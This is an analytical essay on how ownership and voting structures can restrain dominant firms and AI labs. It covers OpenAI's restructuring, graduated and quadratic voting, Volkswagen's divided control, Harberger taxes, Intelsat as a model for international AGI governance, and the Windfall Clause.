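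The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft got about 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47 percent. Share sales since then have probably diluted all these stakes. The foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

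OpenAI presented this as a way to make the foundation one of the best-funded charities in history. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it announced plans to spend $25 billion on health research and protection against the dangers of AI. Critics replied that the nonprofit had given up its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI built the kind of AI it describes.

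The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
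- OpenAI must give the states advance notice of major changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

The third condition shows how little independence the foundation had from the company. At the restructuring, the two boards had the same members, including Altman, except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and only observes the company's board. If the foundation considers dismissing the company's directors, most of its own directors will be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Having two directors from outside the company's board is better than having one, but two can't outvote the rest. By the first test, the restructured OpenAI is in some ways weaker than the version that failed, because most of the directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023 did not work for him.

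OpenAI's foundation does much better than Anthropic's trust on the second test, because it can afford its own staff and experts. But its wealth comes from the company it is supposed to restrain. At the 2025 valuation, if delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $13 billion of its money for health research. Anthropic's trustees would not face that choice, because their trust has no claim on the profits. It is hard to give a foundation plenty of money without giving it an interest in the company's growth, unless the money is invested elsewhere. OpenAI's foundation could move in that direction by gradually selling its shares while keeping the right to appoint the board.

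OpenAI does best on the third test. Two public officials can take the foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose, and their investigations have already helped change the company's plans. Anthropic has no comparable outside supervisor with a duty to the public.

Attorneys general are elected politicians, however, and may favor voters over the charities whose interests they are supposed to represent. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company to raise money for the school it supports. Workers and residents protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale. The trust then rejected a $12.5 billion offer and replaced most of its trustees. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion, including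 more than $850 million that would have belonged to the trust.

A similar problem could arise at OpenAI if it goes public. Fortune (2026) reports that a comparison of the two labs' structures favored Anthropic's, although Anthropic's investors could at that time end its trust by a supermajority vote. One observer told Fortune that if investors disliked OpenAI's structure enough to spoil a share sale, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general would then have to choose between preserving the foundation's powers and protecting the prospects of a very large employer that has promised to stay in California.

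## Which voting rules stop one owner from taking over?

A trust or foundation limits investors by giving votes to people who have no money at stake. A company can also limit its largest shareholder by changing how it counts votes. Many American companies did so in the nineteenth century, before one vote per share became standard.

### Fewer votes for larger holders

Some states capped the share of votes any one shareholder could cast. Pennsylvania limited shareholders of manufacturing companies to a third of the votes each in 1849, and Massachusetts limited railroad shareholders to a tenth each in 1874. Other companies used graduated voting, which gave large holders fewer votes per share. According to *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024), Alexander Hamilton called this a "prudent mean" between one vote per person and one vote per share.

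The first Bank of the United States, which Hamilton designed, gave large shareholders fewer votes per share and capped their total votes. According to the charter summary in the National Monetary Commission's *The First and Second Banks of the United States*, 2 shares carried one vote, 10 carried 5, and 100 carried 20. The maximum was 30 votes, which a shareholder reached at 200 shares.

New York's toll roads, called turnpikes, mostly gave shareholders one vote per share for the first ten shares and one vote for every five after that. Under this rule, Larkfield's founder would have 48 votes for 200 shares, and the pension fund would have 38 votes for 150 shares. The 650 small holders would still have one vote each. The founder would have 6.5 percent of the 736 votes instead of 20 percent.

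In *When did Ownership Separate from Control?*, Hilt (2007) examined the charters of all 812 businesses that New York incorporated between 1790 and 1825. About 48 percent gave one vote per share and 45 percent used graduated voting, but voting rules differed greatly between industries.

| Industry | One vote per share | Graduated voting |
|---|---|---|
| Turnpikes | 1% | 98% |
| Bridges | 55% | 41% |
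| Banks | 63% | 26% |
| Insurance and finance | 93% | 3% |
| Manufacturing | 91% | 2% |

### Did the limits protect customers or investors?

Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler argued in 2014 that limits on large shareholders' votes protected customers. Farmers and merchants often bought shares in a road, canal or bank because they needed to use it. Many of these businesses had a local monopoly, so anyone who took control could raise the tolls or favour their own trade. The limits kept control with the users, much as in a consumer cooperative. A factory that sold cloth in a competitive market had less need for such a rule.

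The contrast between turnpikes and factories in New York fits this argument well, but it is weak evidence of what shareholders would have chosen. Turnpikes account for about four fifths of the graduated charters in Hilt's data, and a state law of 1807 imposed the rule on them. Many charters also fixed the tolls, which already gave customers some protection.

Virginia's voting rules are harder to explain. A shareholder with 500 shares had 108 votes under the state's 1817 turnpike law but only 52 under its 1837 manufacturing law. If the limits had existed mainly to protect customers, the turnpike law should have been stricter.

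*Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations* (Hilt 2013) favours the view that graduated voting helped small investors protect themselves from controlling shareholders. Directors could legally do business with their own companies on generous terms, and on average they held about 40 percent of the votes. Among companies with traded shares, those that placed tighter limits on large holders' votes were worth more than others in the same industry. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that outside investors valued the limits. This view is compatible with the explanation that graduated voting protected customers, since a farmer who owned shares in a turnpike could lose money both as an investor and as a customer.

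### Why the limits disappeared

By 1900 most states had moved to one vote per share. Hansmann and Pargendler think customers no longer needed the old voting limits once they had better protection, such as price regulation. Hilt points out that graduated voting made elections cumbersome, discouraged takeovers and was easy to evade.

*Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* adds that the limits helped managers who collected proxies. On the turnpike scale, Larkfield's managers could fill the whole board with proxies from 369 small holders, who own only 37 percent of the company. With one vote per share, they would need 501. Wealthy investors therefore had good reason to demand full votes to resist managers who owned little stock. Hilt's data offer some support, because companies whose directors owned little stock were more likely to restrict large holders' votes. The evidence is circumstantial,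 but it agrees with Roe's point that power taken from large shareholders often goes to managers.

Delaware still allows companies to limit large shareholders' votes. In 1977 its supreme court upheld a railroad's graduated voting scale, which gave a shareholder with 28 percent of the stock only about 3 percent of the votes. American stock exchanges generally stop listed companies from imposing such limits on existing shareholders, so a company that wants a limit has to adopt it before going public, when the founders usually control the decision.

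### Quadratic voting

Voting caps apply regardless of how much a decision matters to each shareholder. In *Quadratic voting as efficient corporate governance*, Posner and Weyl propose that shareholders buy votes on each question, paying the square of the number they buy. If the unit is a dollar, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The company can then return the money to all shareholders in equal amounts, or by another rule that nobody can affect by voting.

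The square matters because it makes each extra vote more expensive than the last. Suppose a shareholder would gain or lose *v* dollars from a decision and thinks each extra vote has a probability *p* of changing the outcome. Buying *n* votes is worth *pvn* and costs *n*², so the best number to buy is

*n* = *pv* / 2

If everyone has the same *p*, each person's votes are proportional to what they have at stake. If every vote instead had the same price, the people with the most at stake could keep buying votes and outvote everyone else.

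For example, a company with 100 shareholders, each holding one share, is considering moving its factory. Ninety shareholders would each gain $400. The other ten own businesses near the factory and would each lose $6,000. Everyone thinks an extra vote has a 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome.

| | Mild majority | Intense minority |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 90 | 10 |
| Gain or loss for each | +$400 | −$6,000 |
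| Votes each buys | 2 | 30 |
| Cost to each | $4 | $900 |
| Total votes | 180 | 300 |
| Total gain or loss | +$36,000 | −$60,000 |

With one vote per share, the move would pass by 90 to 10. Under quadratic voting it fails, which is economically efficient because the losses would exceed the gains.

Posner and Weyl claim efficiency only "under reasonable conditions". Voters must know what a decision is worth to them, roughly agree on the chance that one vote will change the outcome, and act independently. These conditions are hard to meet. If the ninety shareholders agreed to buy four votes each, they would spend $16 apiece and win by 360 to 300. A rich shareholder could also pay for a campaign that persuades others to buy votes, without making a deal with them.

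Quadratic voting would be a weak defence against a controlling owner even if it worked perfectly. It would produce a tie on Larkfield's overpriced purchase from its founder, because the founder gained the $4 million that the other shareholders lost. It also counts only shareholders' gains and losses, so a dangerous product that made them $10 million and cost the public $1 billion would pass easily.

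### Square-root voting and the problem of nominees

In *Quadratic Vote Buying, Square Root Voting, and Corporate Governance*, Posner and Weyl (2013) describe a simpler version without payments, in which each shareholder's votes equal the square root of their shares. They present it as protection for minority shareholders that does not depend on courts. Larkfield's founder would have 14 votes and the other shareholders would have more than 660, easily enough to defeat the overpriced deal.

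But small holders could use the same rule against a large one. If one owner had 600 of 1,000 shares and 400 people had one each, the owner would have about 24 votes and the small holders would have 400. The small holders could pass a plan that helped them and cost the owner a lot of money.

The bigger weakness is that an investor can get more votes by dividing the shares among nominees, who hold them in name only. Someone with 1,000,000 shares has 1,000 votes under a square-root rule. If 100 nominees hold 10,000 shares each, every nominee has 100 votes and the investor controls 10,000. In general, dividing *S* shares equally among *m* nominees gives

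*m* × √(*S*/*m*) = √(*mS*)

so a hundred names multiply the votes by ten. With a million nominees, the investor would be back to one vote per share.

One owner can get around both voting caps and quadratic voting by acting through nominees. Under a 20 percent cap, three nominees with 20 percent each can give the owner a majority. Under quadratic voting, 30 votes cost $900 for one buyer but only $90 if ten nominees buy three each.

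Investors in the second Bank of the United States, which had the same voting scale as the first, discovered almost at once that they could get around it by splitting up their shares. In 1818 a writer alleged that the bank's southern shareholders had got one vote per share by transferring shares to friends and collecting their proxies. A holder of 3,000 shares had only 30 votes, but could cast 3,000 by transferring one share to each of 3,000 friends and voting as their proxy. The next year Congress passed a law placing special requirements on anyone casting more than 30 votes, including proxies. The bank's charter also required voters to have held their shares for three months, which delayed splitting but didn't prevent it.

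Virginia's 1837 bank law let others challenge shareholders to swear that they really owned their shares and had not divided them to gain votes. In the 1870s, large shareholders of a North Carolina railroad were still dividing their stock to get around the railroad's graduated voting scale, until a judge stopped them in 1877.

Modern identity checks would have to go beyond the share register, because the registered owner of most American listed stock is Cede & Co., a nominee for the central securities depository. Investors generally have to disclose a stake only when it passes 5 percent, so many nominees with smaller stakes could stay hidden. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted American companies from a rule requiring them to report their real owners. Britain does better, because a public company there can demand to know who has an interest in its shares and can ask a court to suspend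 those shares' votes if it gets no answer.

Identity checks can expose false names but not collusion. A hundred friends who really own their shares can agree to vote the same way, and that agreement is hard to prove. A strict rule against voting together would also catch small shareholders who organise against management. Companies would also need to decide whether an asset manager like BlackRock counts as one holder or as hundreds of separate funds. Counting each fund separately would let one stewardship team keep nearly all its influence.

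Cumulative voting avoids the problem because votes stay proportional to shares. Illinois put it in its constitution in 1870, and by 1900 a dozen states had done the same. At Larkfield, each share would carry five votes in an election for five directors, and a shareholder could give all five to one candidate. Any group with 167 of the 1,000 shares could then be sure of a seat, no matter how many names the shares were held under. A founder with 501 shares could fill only three seats if the others coordinated. The founder would still win most board votes, but the other two directors could ask questions and see the company's papers.

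### Volkswagen's divided control

Another approach is to leave votes proportional to shares but require broader agreement for important decisions. A supermajority rule sets a threshold well above half, which lets a minority block a proposal. A class vote requires separate approval from each kind of shareholder, so even a class with little money invested can refuse. *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl's paper on democratic politics, lists supermajorities among the devices that "misfire" by causing gridlock or corruption, and Volkswagen has experienced some of both.

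After the Second World War, nobody clearly owned the German carmaker. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony settled their competing claims by turning it into a stock corporation under the Volkswagen Law of 1960. Each kept 20 percent and the public bought the rest. The law contained several safeguards:

- No shareholder could cast more than 20 percent of the votes.
- Major changes, such as a new charter, needed more than 80 percent of the capital represented at the meeting. Most German companies require 75 percent.
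- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board while they owned shares.
- Building or moving a factory needed two thirds of the supervisory board.

The federal government sold its shares in 1988, but Lower Saxony kept its stake. Workers elect ten of the board's 20 members under German codetermination law.

These rules faced their main test when the sports-car maker Porsche, controlled by the Porsche and Piëch families, tried to take over Volkswagen. By 2007 Porsche owned about 31 percent of Volkswagen's voting stock but could cast only 20 percent of the votes. In October 2008 it revealed that it had 42.6 percent and options connected to another 31.5 percent. It was aiming for 75 percent, which would normally let a parent company direct a subsidiary and use its cash. At Volkswagen it needed more than 80 percent, which it could not reach without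 Lower Saxony, which held just over 20 percent.

Porsche had borrowed more than €10 billion for its attempt to take over Volkswagen and ran into trouble as credit became scarce. Volkswagen ended up buying Porsche's car business. Lower Saxony's blocking stake prevented Porsche from using Volkswagen's cash, although the financial crisis also did much to defeat the plan.

The supermajority rule limits what the families can do with their control of Volkswagen, but it didn't stop them from gaining a majority of the votes. In 2025 their holding company had 53.3 percent of Volkswagen's votes and 31.9 percent of its capital. Half of the holding company's own capital is non-voting stock that outsiders can buy, so the families may bear as little as 16 percent of Volkswagen's losses.

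### What the European court decided

The European Commission argued that the Volkswagen Law discouraged investors from other countries. In October 2007 the European Court of Justice agreed that the law illegally restricted the free movement of capital by reserving seats for the government and by combining the voting cap with the 20 percent blocking stake. Germany repealed the cap and the legal right to the seats in 2008 but kept the 80 percent rule.

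The Commission sued again and lost in October 2013. The court held that it had originally ruled against the blocking stake only in combination with the cap, and that Germany had therefore complied. It did not rule that a blocking stake is always lawful by itself. Volkswagen's own charter still lets Lower Saxony appoint two board members while it owns at least 15 percent of the voting stock.

### Bargains among insiders

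Division of control at Volkswagen depends on the decision.

| Decision | Approval needed | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter | More than 80% of the capital represented | The families or Lower Saxony |
| Building or moving a factory | Two thirds of the supervisory board | The worker representatives |
| Most other board decisions | A simple majority, with the chair breaking ties | No single group, unless others abstain |

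Lower Saxony's two seats and labour's ten make a majority of Volkswagen's board, which gives both a reason to protect local jobs. The state has 20 percent of the votes but only about 12 percent of the capital, so its politicians face the same temptation as the minister who wanted to save Larkfield's plant. In late 2024 Volkswagen's management considered closing German factories. After months of negotiation, it agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies and dropped the idea of immediate closures. Labour and the state could slow the cuts and change their form, but they didn't prevent them.

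When several groups can block one another, managers may try to buy their cooperation. Workers at Volkswagen had a lot of formal power, which gave managers a reason to buy their leader's support. In 2005 it emerged that the company had paid for luxury trips and prostitutes for members of its works council, the body that represents employees. The personnel director, Peter Hartz, admitted approving almost €2 million in improper bonuses for the council's head, Klaus Volkert, who also sat on the supervisory board. Hartz received a suspended sentence in 2007, and Volkert was sentenced to prison in 2008.

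Divided control also failed to expose a much larger wrong. Volkswagen had put software in about 11 million diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. In April 2015 the board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but the worker representatives, Lower Saxony and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Five months later American regulators revealed the cheating, and Winterkorn resigned too.

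The corporate governance scholar Charles Elson and two colleagues blamed Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal partly on a board made up mostly of representatives of the families, the state and labour, with few independent members. That is plausible, but Daimler, which had no controlling shareholder, also paid to settle American claims over diesel emissions. Volkswagen's structure may have made supervision worse without being the main cause.

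Hayden and Bodie (2019), in *Reconstructing the Corporation*, defend shared control by shareholders and employees because both take part in production. They answer the worry that the two groups would disagree by pointing out that shareholders' interests differ too. Volkswagen shows a limit of their proposal. Shareholders and workers can both benefit from selling a harmful product, and the people breathing the cars' exhaust had no votes on the board except indirectly, through Lower Saxony.

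### Voting rules for an emergency

Shareholder votes are too slow for a safety emergency. A Delaware company must normally give at least ten days' notice of a meeting, while an AI lab may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. Voting caps and cumulative voting wouldn't delay the withdrawal, because they affect who elects the directors and leave the board free to act. They suit an AI lab better than a rule that requires several groups to approve every important decision.

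The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties don't agree. A safety committee with a veto over releases can cause delay but can't force the lab to take a risk, because without agreement the model stays unreleased. But a veto over withdrawing a model already on sale could let one group that profits from it, such as investors or employees, keep a dangerous product available.

Suppose four groups review each release, and each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a real danger and a 5 percent chance of objecting to a safe model. If their judgments are independent and any one of them can stop a release, the lab stops 94 percent of dangerous models but also 19 percent of safe ones. If all four must agree to stop it, the lab stops only 6 percent of dangerous models. If the groups all relied on the same chief executive for information, the first rule would stop fewer than 94 percent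 of dangerous models.

One compromise is to let any of the groups halt a release or a training run for a short period, such as two weeks, after which the halt ends unless a majority of the board votes to extend it. This would allow a fast response without giving anyone a permanent veto to trade for jobs, money or contracts. The board should also be able to withdraw a model by a simple majority, and the chief executive should be able to do so alone until the board meets.

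Class votes and supermajorities suit decisions that are slow to make and hard to reverse, such as selling the lab, publishing a powerful model's weights or abolishing the lab's safety committee. Requiring them for every charter change would be a mistake, because an owner with a 20 percent stake could then block stronger safety rules as easily as weaker ones. A lab could require a supermajority to remove a safeguard and a simple majority to add one, but its lawyers would have to define which changes count as removing or adding a safeguard before a dispute arose.

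## Can ownership be designed to move power away from a dominant firm?

Shareholders of the second Bank of the United States got around its voting cap by lending shares to their friends, and people will look for similar ways around any new ownership rule. Mechanism design is the study of rules that produce an intended outcome even when every participant acts in their own interest. A designer has to ask what outcome the rules should produce, who takes part, what each participant knows that the others don't, and how each could cheat.

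Some small companies already use a shotgun clause to resolve deadlocks between owners. Suppose two people each own half of a bakery and can't agree. One of them names a price for a half, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. If both know that each half is worth $500,000, the first owner loses by naming any other figure, because the partner would buy at $400,000 and sell at $600,000. Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier argue in *Private and Judicial Resolution of Business Deadlock* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) that courts should impose such clauses more often, because they encourage a fair price without an appraiser.

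The clause works badly between unequal partners. Spier, quoted in New York Business Divorce (2017), warns that a better-informed partner can buy when the named price is too low and sell when it is too high. A partner who can't raise the money can't buy. Both weaknesses matter for a dominant company, which usually has more information and money than the people it has power over.

### Votes in proportion to market power

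A competition authority that finds a firm too dominant can break it up, block its mergers or forbid particular conduct. In *Economic Democracy and Market Power* (2020), Hitzig, Meagher and colleagues suggest giving a say in the firm to the people it has market power over. Their "stakeholder remedies" could be board seats, a legal duty to serve these people, or permission for them to bargain together without breaking competition law. The firm would keep the advantages of its size but find it harder to exploit anyone.

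Each group's influence would depend on how much market power the firm has over it. Economists often measure power over customers by the markup, the part of the price above the cost of making one more unit, and power over workers by the gap between their pay and the revenue one more worker adds. Suppose Larkfield sells robots for $70,000 each and they cost $40,000 each to make, so the markup is 43 percent of the price. It pays engineers $180,000 each, and each adds $200,000 in revenue, so the gap is 10 percent of what they add. If each group's share of the board votes were half its percentage, customers would get about 21 percent of the votes, engineers 5 percent and shareholders the other 74 percent. The choice of half is arbitrary, and Hitzig and colleagues leave the real formula to later research.

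Larkfield knows its costs better than any regulator, so it would have a reason to exaggerate them. AI labs would be even harder to measure. Answering one more question costs a lab very little compared with training the model, so a lab can have a large markup and still lose money.

A firm could avoid sharing votes by shrinking until it had less market power, which Hitzig and colleagues see as acceptable. This would be a good result if Larkfield shrank by selling a division to a new competitor. But a monopolist could also shrink by making fewer robots and charging more for each one, so the regulator would have to measure market power rather than size. The share of votes a firm must give up should also rise gradually with its market power, or a firm near the threshold might turn customers away to stay below it.

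Groups with votes may also exploit one another. Hitzig and colleagues mention worker cooperatives that turned into protectionist guilds and consumer cooperatives that mistreated their workers, which is partly why they want proportional votes. Some customers are also powerful already. If Anthropic's customers voted according to their spending, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have much of the influence, because they sell its models through their clouds. Giving each account one vote would encourage people to create fake accounts. Hitzig and colleagues leave open whether customers who are also competitors should get a seat, and what to do when a government is a major customer. If the Pentagon had held a seat in 2026, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

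Weaker remedies of this kind already exist. Competition settlements with ASCAP and BMI, which license music for songwriters and publishers, let radio and television stations challenge their fees in court. Visa and Mastercard agreed in a private settlement to bargain with merchants as a group. An AI lab could similarly let businesses that build products on its models elect representatives with the right to ask an independent arbitrator to review a sudden price rise or loss of access. This would limit the lab's power over people who depend on it, but would not protect people who neither buy from the lab nor work for it.

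### One vote for each group

In *Antitrust by Interior Means*, the law professor Ramsi Woodcock (2023) proposes a simpler system that doesn't require measuring market power. Workers, suppliers, shareholders and consumers would each vote among themselves, and each group would then cast a single vote for every board seat. Larkfield's shareholders would have a quarter of the votes whether it had ten rivals or none. Because all four groups vote on every seat, no director would owe the job to just one of them. Woodcock thinks this would avoid the deadlock he expects if each group chose its own directors.

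Woodcock argues that a firm overcharges one group only when another group controls the firm and can collect the money. If no group has control, each should support competitive prices for the others in return for their support. However, three groups could join against the fourth. In the earlier pricing example, a Larkfield monopoly would charge its customers $900,000 a year above cost, so the other three groups could take $300,000 each. Woodcock replies that any of the three might be the next victim, so they all have a reason to defend a general rule of competitive prices. They would also struggle to agree on some other division of the gains, because each group would have to reveal what its dealings with the firm are worth and would have a reason to lie.

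That reply is weaker when some groups could help shareholders exploit customers at little risk to themselves. Scarce AI researchers, for example, can move to another lab, and Nvidia has more power over most labs than they have over it.

Woodcock admits that managers would have more freedom under four divided groups, but thinks less monopoly pricing may be worth it. He points to American companies after the Second World War, when small shareholders left managers in charge but unions and the threat of regulation restrained them. AT&T, then a monopoly, tried to keep a month of local calls cheaper than a medium pizza with two toppings. This suggests that outside pressure can restrain a monopoly's managers, but it isn't evidence about board votes, because workers and customers didn't elect AT&T's board.

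People harmed by a firm they don't do business with would get no vote. Woodcock argues that courts can protect them by making the firm pay damages. That may work for ordinary pollution, but not for an AI accident that does more damage than the lab's assets could cover.

No large company seems to elect its board this way. An AI lab could test the idea cheaply by asking its staff, customers and suppliers to hold advisory votes on directors before the shareholders vote. The lab would learn how many customers take part and whether the groups disagree.

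### Owners who must name a price

A founder who loses some votes can still refuse to sell, but partial common ownership would remove that right. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) describes a version in which the holder of an asset declares its value, pays a yearly tax on that value and must sell to anyone who offers that amount. The economist Arnold Harberger first proposed such a tax in 1965 as a way to raise revenue.

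Posner and Weyl later suggested a tax rate of about 7 percent in a book that the Cato Institute criticized in its review, *Radical Markets*. At that rate, an owner who values an asset at $100 million and declares that value pays $7 million a year. Declaring $60 million would save $2.8 million a year in tax, but anyone could then buy the asset for $40 million less than it is worth to its owner. Declaring $140 million would make a sale less likely but add $2.8 million a year to the tax.

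Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, work out when honesty pays best. Suppose an asset is worth *v* to its owner, who declares a price *p*. If *q* is the chance that someone buys it at that price and *τ* is the tax rate, the owner's expected gain from declaring *p* instead of *v* is

(*p* − *v*)(*q* − *τ*)

Suppose an asset is worth $100 million to its owner, the tax is 7 percent of the declared value, and an honest declaration brings a 7 percent chance of sale at that price. If the owner declares $140 million and the chance of sale falls to 2 percent, the expected loss compared with declaring honestly is $2 million. If the owner declares $60 million and the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected loss is $5.2 million. Owners gain by overstating the value when the tax rate is lower than the chance of sale at an honest price, and by understating it when the tax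 rate is higher.

The tax also discourages owners from improving what they own. Suppose an asset earns $12 million a year and investors want a 5 percent return. It is worth $240 million without the tax and $12/(0.05 + *τ*) million with it. The last column shows the most an owner would spend on an improvement that adds $1.2 million a year.

| Yearly tax rate | Value of the asset | Tax per year | Most the owner would spend |
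|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $240 million | $0 | $24 million |
| 2.5% | $160 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| 7% | $100 million | $7 million | $10 million |

If the improvement costs $15 million, the owner will make it at a tax rate of 2.5 percent but not at 7 percent. In Weyl and Zhang's simulations, a rate of about 2.5 percent is nearly optimal and raises the value that assets produce by about 4 percent. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting the tax at half the rate at which similar assets already change hands. *Equitable Continuous Organizations with Self-Assessed Valuations* (2022) finds the same trade-off for shares in an organisation, where high taxes help shares reach the people who value them most and low taxes encourage investment.

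Posner and Weyl want to use the tax to make takeovers easier. Shareholders would post a price for each of their shares, asking more for the later ones because only someone seeking control would buy those. A buyer could add up the posted prices and take over the company without negotiating.

That would make entrenchment expensive. Suppose a founder's controlling stake is worth $100 million to the founder, but a richer buyer would pay $1 billion for it. To keep the stake, the founder would have to declare its value at more than $1 billion and pay over $70 million a year in tax. A founder protecting an AI lab from a reckless buyer would face the same bill as one protecting only their own job. Anthropic's trust would be worse off than either founder, since it has no income to pay the tax and could easily lose the share that elects most of the board.

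The highest bidder for a firm may also be the worst owner for everyone else. In the earlier pricing example, Larkfield and its rival Brackwell each earn $400,000 a year when they compete, while a monopoly would earn $900,000. An outside buyer would gain $400,000 a year from owning Larkfield, but Brackwell would gain $500,000, so it could outbid the outsider and create the monopoly unless competition law blocked the purchase.

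Posner and Weyl concede that the tax works poorly when each shareholder has little chance of deciding a takeover, and suggest combining it with quadratic voting. The Cato Institute's review objects that most property has close substitutes, so its owners have little market power to begin with. This objection is strong for ordinary shares but not for a controlling stake, which has no substitute. The law professor Fennell thinks the tax is unworkable in its original form because the value of one asset often depends on others. For instance, a lab's chips and data centre are worth much more together, but a buyer could take only one of them. Posner and Weyl would let owners tie some assets together, but an owner could then tie everything into a bundle that few people can afford. Weyl later criticised their book in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, published by RadicalxChange.

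Prewitt and Henderson (2024), in *PCO*, propose splitting each corporate share in two. People could buy and sell temporary licences to choose the company's leaders, while employees, investors and the local community would hold permanent, unsellable rights over its charter. They admit that auctions for money are the main weakness of partial common ownership, and would eventually let only members of a community bid, using the community's own currency. Splitting the shares would stop a rich buyer from gaining control of the charter, but not from choosing the chief executive.

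Taiwan once tried self-assessed taxes, but only the government could force a sale. RadicalxChange and Serpentine, a London gallery, are working on a version for art. In *Depreciating Licenses*, Weyl and Zhang (2022) recommend a related design for licences to use public resources, and Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang apply it to radio frequencies in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*.

A cloud company could try the tax on reserved AI chips. Each customer would post a price at which others could take over its reservation, which would discourage hoarding. The largest labs would probably win most of the chips, so the company could set some aside for universities and small firms to bid on. The cloud company would keep all its power over supply and prices.

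### Intelsat and shared ownership by countries

Several governments can also keep a rich buyer from taking over a project by owning it together and limiting how many votes each can have. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have weighted their members' votes since the end of the Second World War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends the less famous example of Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested money and received votes according to how much they used the system.

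The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5 percent. But 14 types of important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, such as those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay them but not block them forever.

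The United States had promised to renegotiate in order to get a quick agreement. The permanent terms of 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent and took management of the system away from the American company COMSAT. By 1996, COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19 percent in an organisation with 139 member countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Under the formula for one block among many small holders, a drop from 40 to 19 percent of the votes reduces a member's power from 67 to 23 percent, although some of Intelsat's other members were fairly large.

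Spreading votes among Intelsat's owners didn't protect customers. Many of the owners were state telephone monopolies that could influence who offered satellite services in their own countries. GAO warned that they had a financial incentive to favour Intelsat over its competitors, and cited an analysis showing that they charged large markups on Intelsat's services. Rivals also complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits, and Intelsat's leaders thought it made decisions too slowly. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) reports that Intelsat's board later approved a sale to four private investors.

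The philosopher William MacAskill sets out an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and eight other founding countries would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.

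Companies could own part of the project without voting, which could upset this balance. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the vote count excluded it, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is more than two thirds. Only the rule about founders would still restrain the United States, which would need five of the other eight founders to agree.

MacAskill proposes two safeguards in addition to voting. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These safeguards address the danger that the strongest member might take the technology and leave, which Intelsat hardly faced.

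The project would also have a monopoly, because its members would ban other frontier training runs. Countries that refused its terms would lose access to AI-related trade. MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively and lists concentration of power among his main worries. His draft treaty, like Intelsat's first agreement, provides for permanent terms to be set later. But the Americans gave up votes in Intelsat because they expected their technological lead to shrink. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to give up votes.

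An AI company could test shared ownership on a smaller scale by founding a model-testing centre with other labs and several governments. No member would have more than 40 percent of the votes, and the members would renegotiate the terms on a fixed date. The centre would give governments some influence over the labs without giving citizens any more power over their governments.

### The Windfall Clause

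A company will more readily agree to share money it may never earn than to share control. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy.

Suppose a company promises 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of any profit between 1 and 10 percent. If world output is $120 trillion, the company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. With a profit of $2 trillion, it owes 1 percent of $1.08 trillion and 20 percent of $800 billion, or about $171 billion in total.

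The promise costs the company little because it will probably never have to pay. If it does have to pay, it will be one of the richest companies in history and able to fight the claim. Its managers will know more about its profits than anyone else. They could spend the money on data centres before it counts as profit, or move it to a related company that never made the promise. A claim on revenue would be harder to avoid, but would fall heavily on companies with thin margins.

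OpenAI's old profit caps were the closest real test, but the 2025 restructuring abolished them before the company had large profits to share. A lab that wanted to make a stronger promise could give the claim on profits above a cap to an outside trustee with the right to inspect its accounts, sue, and veto changes to the terms.

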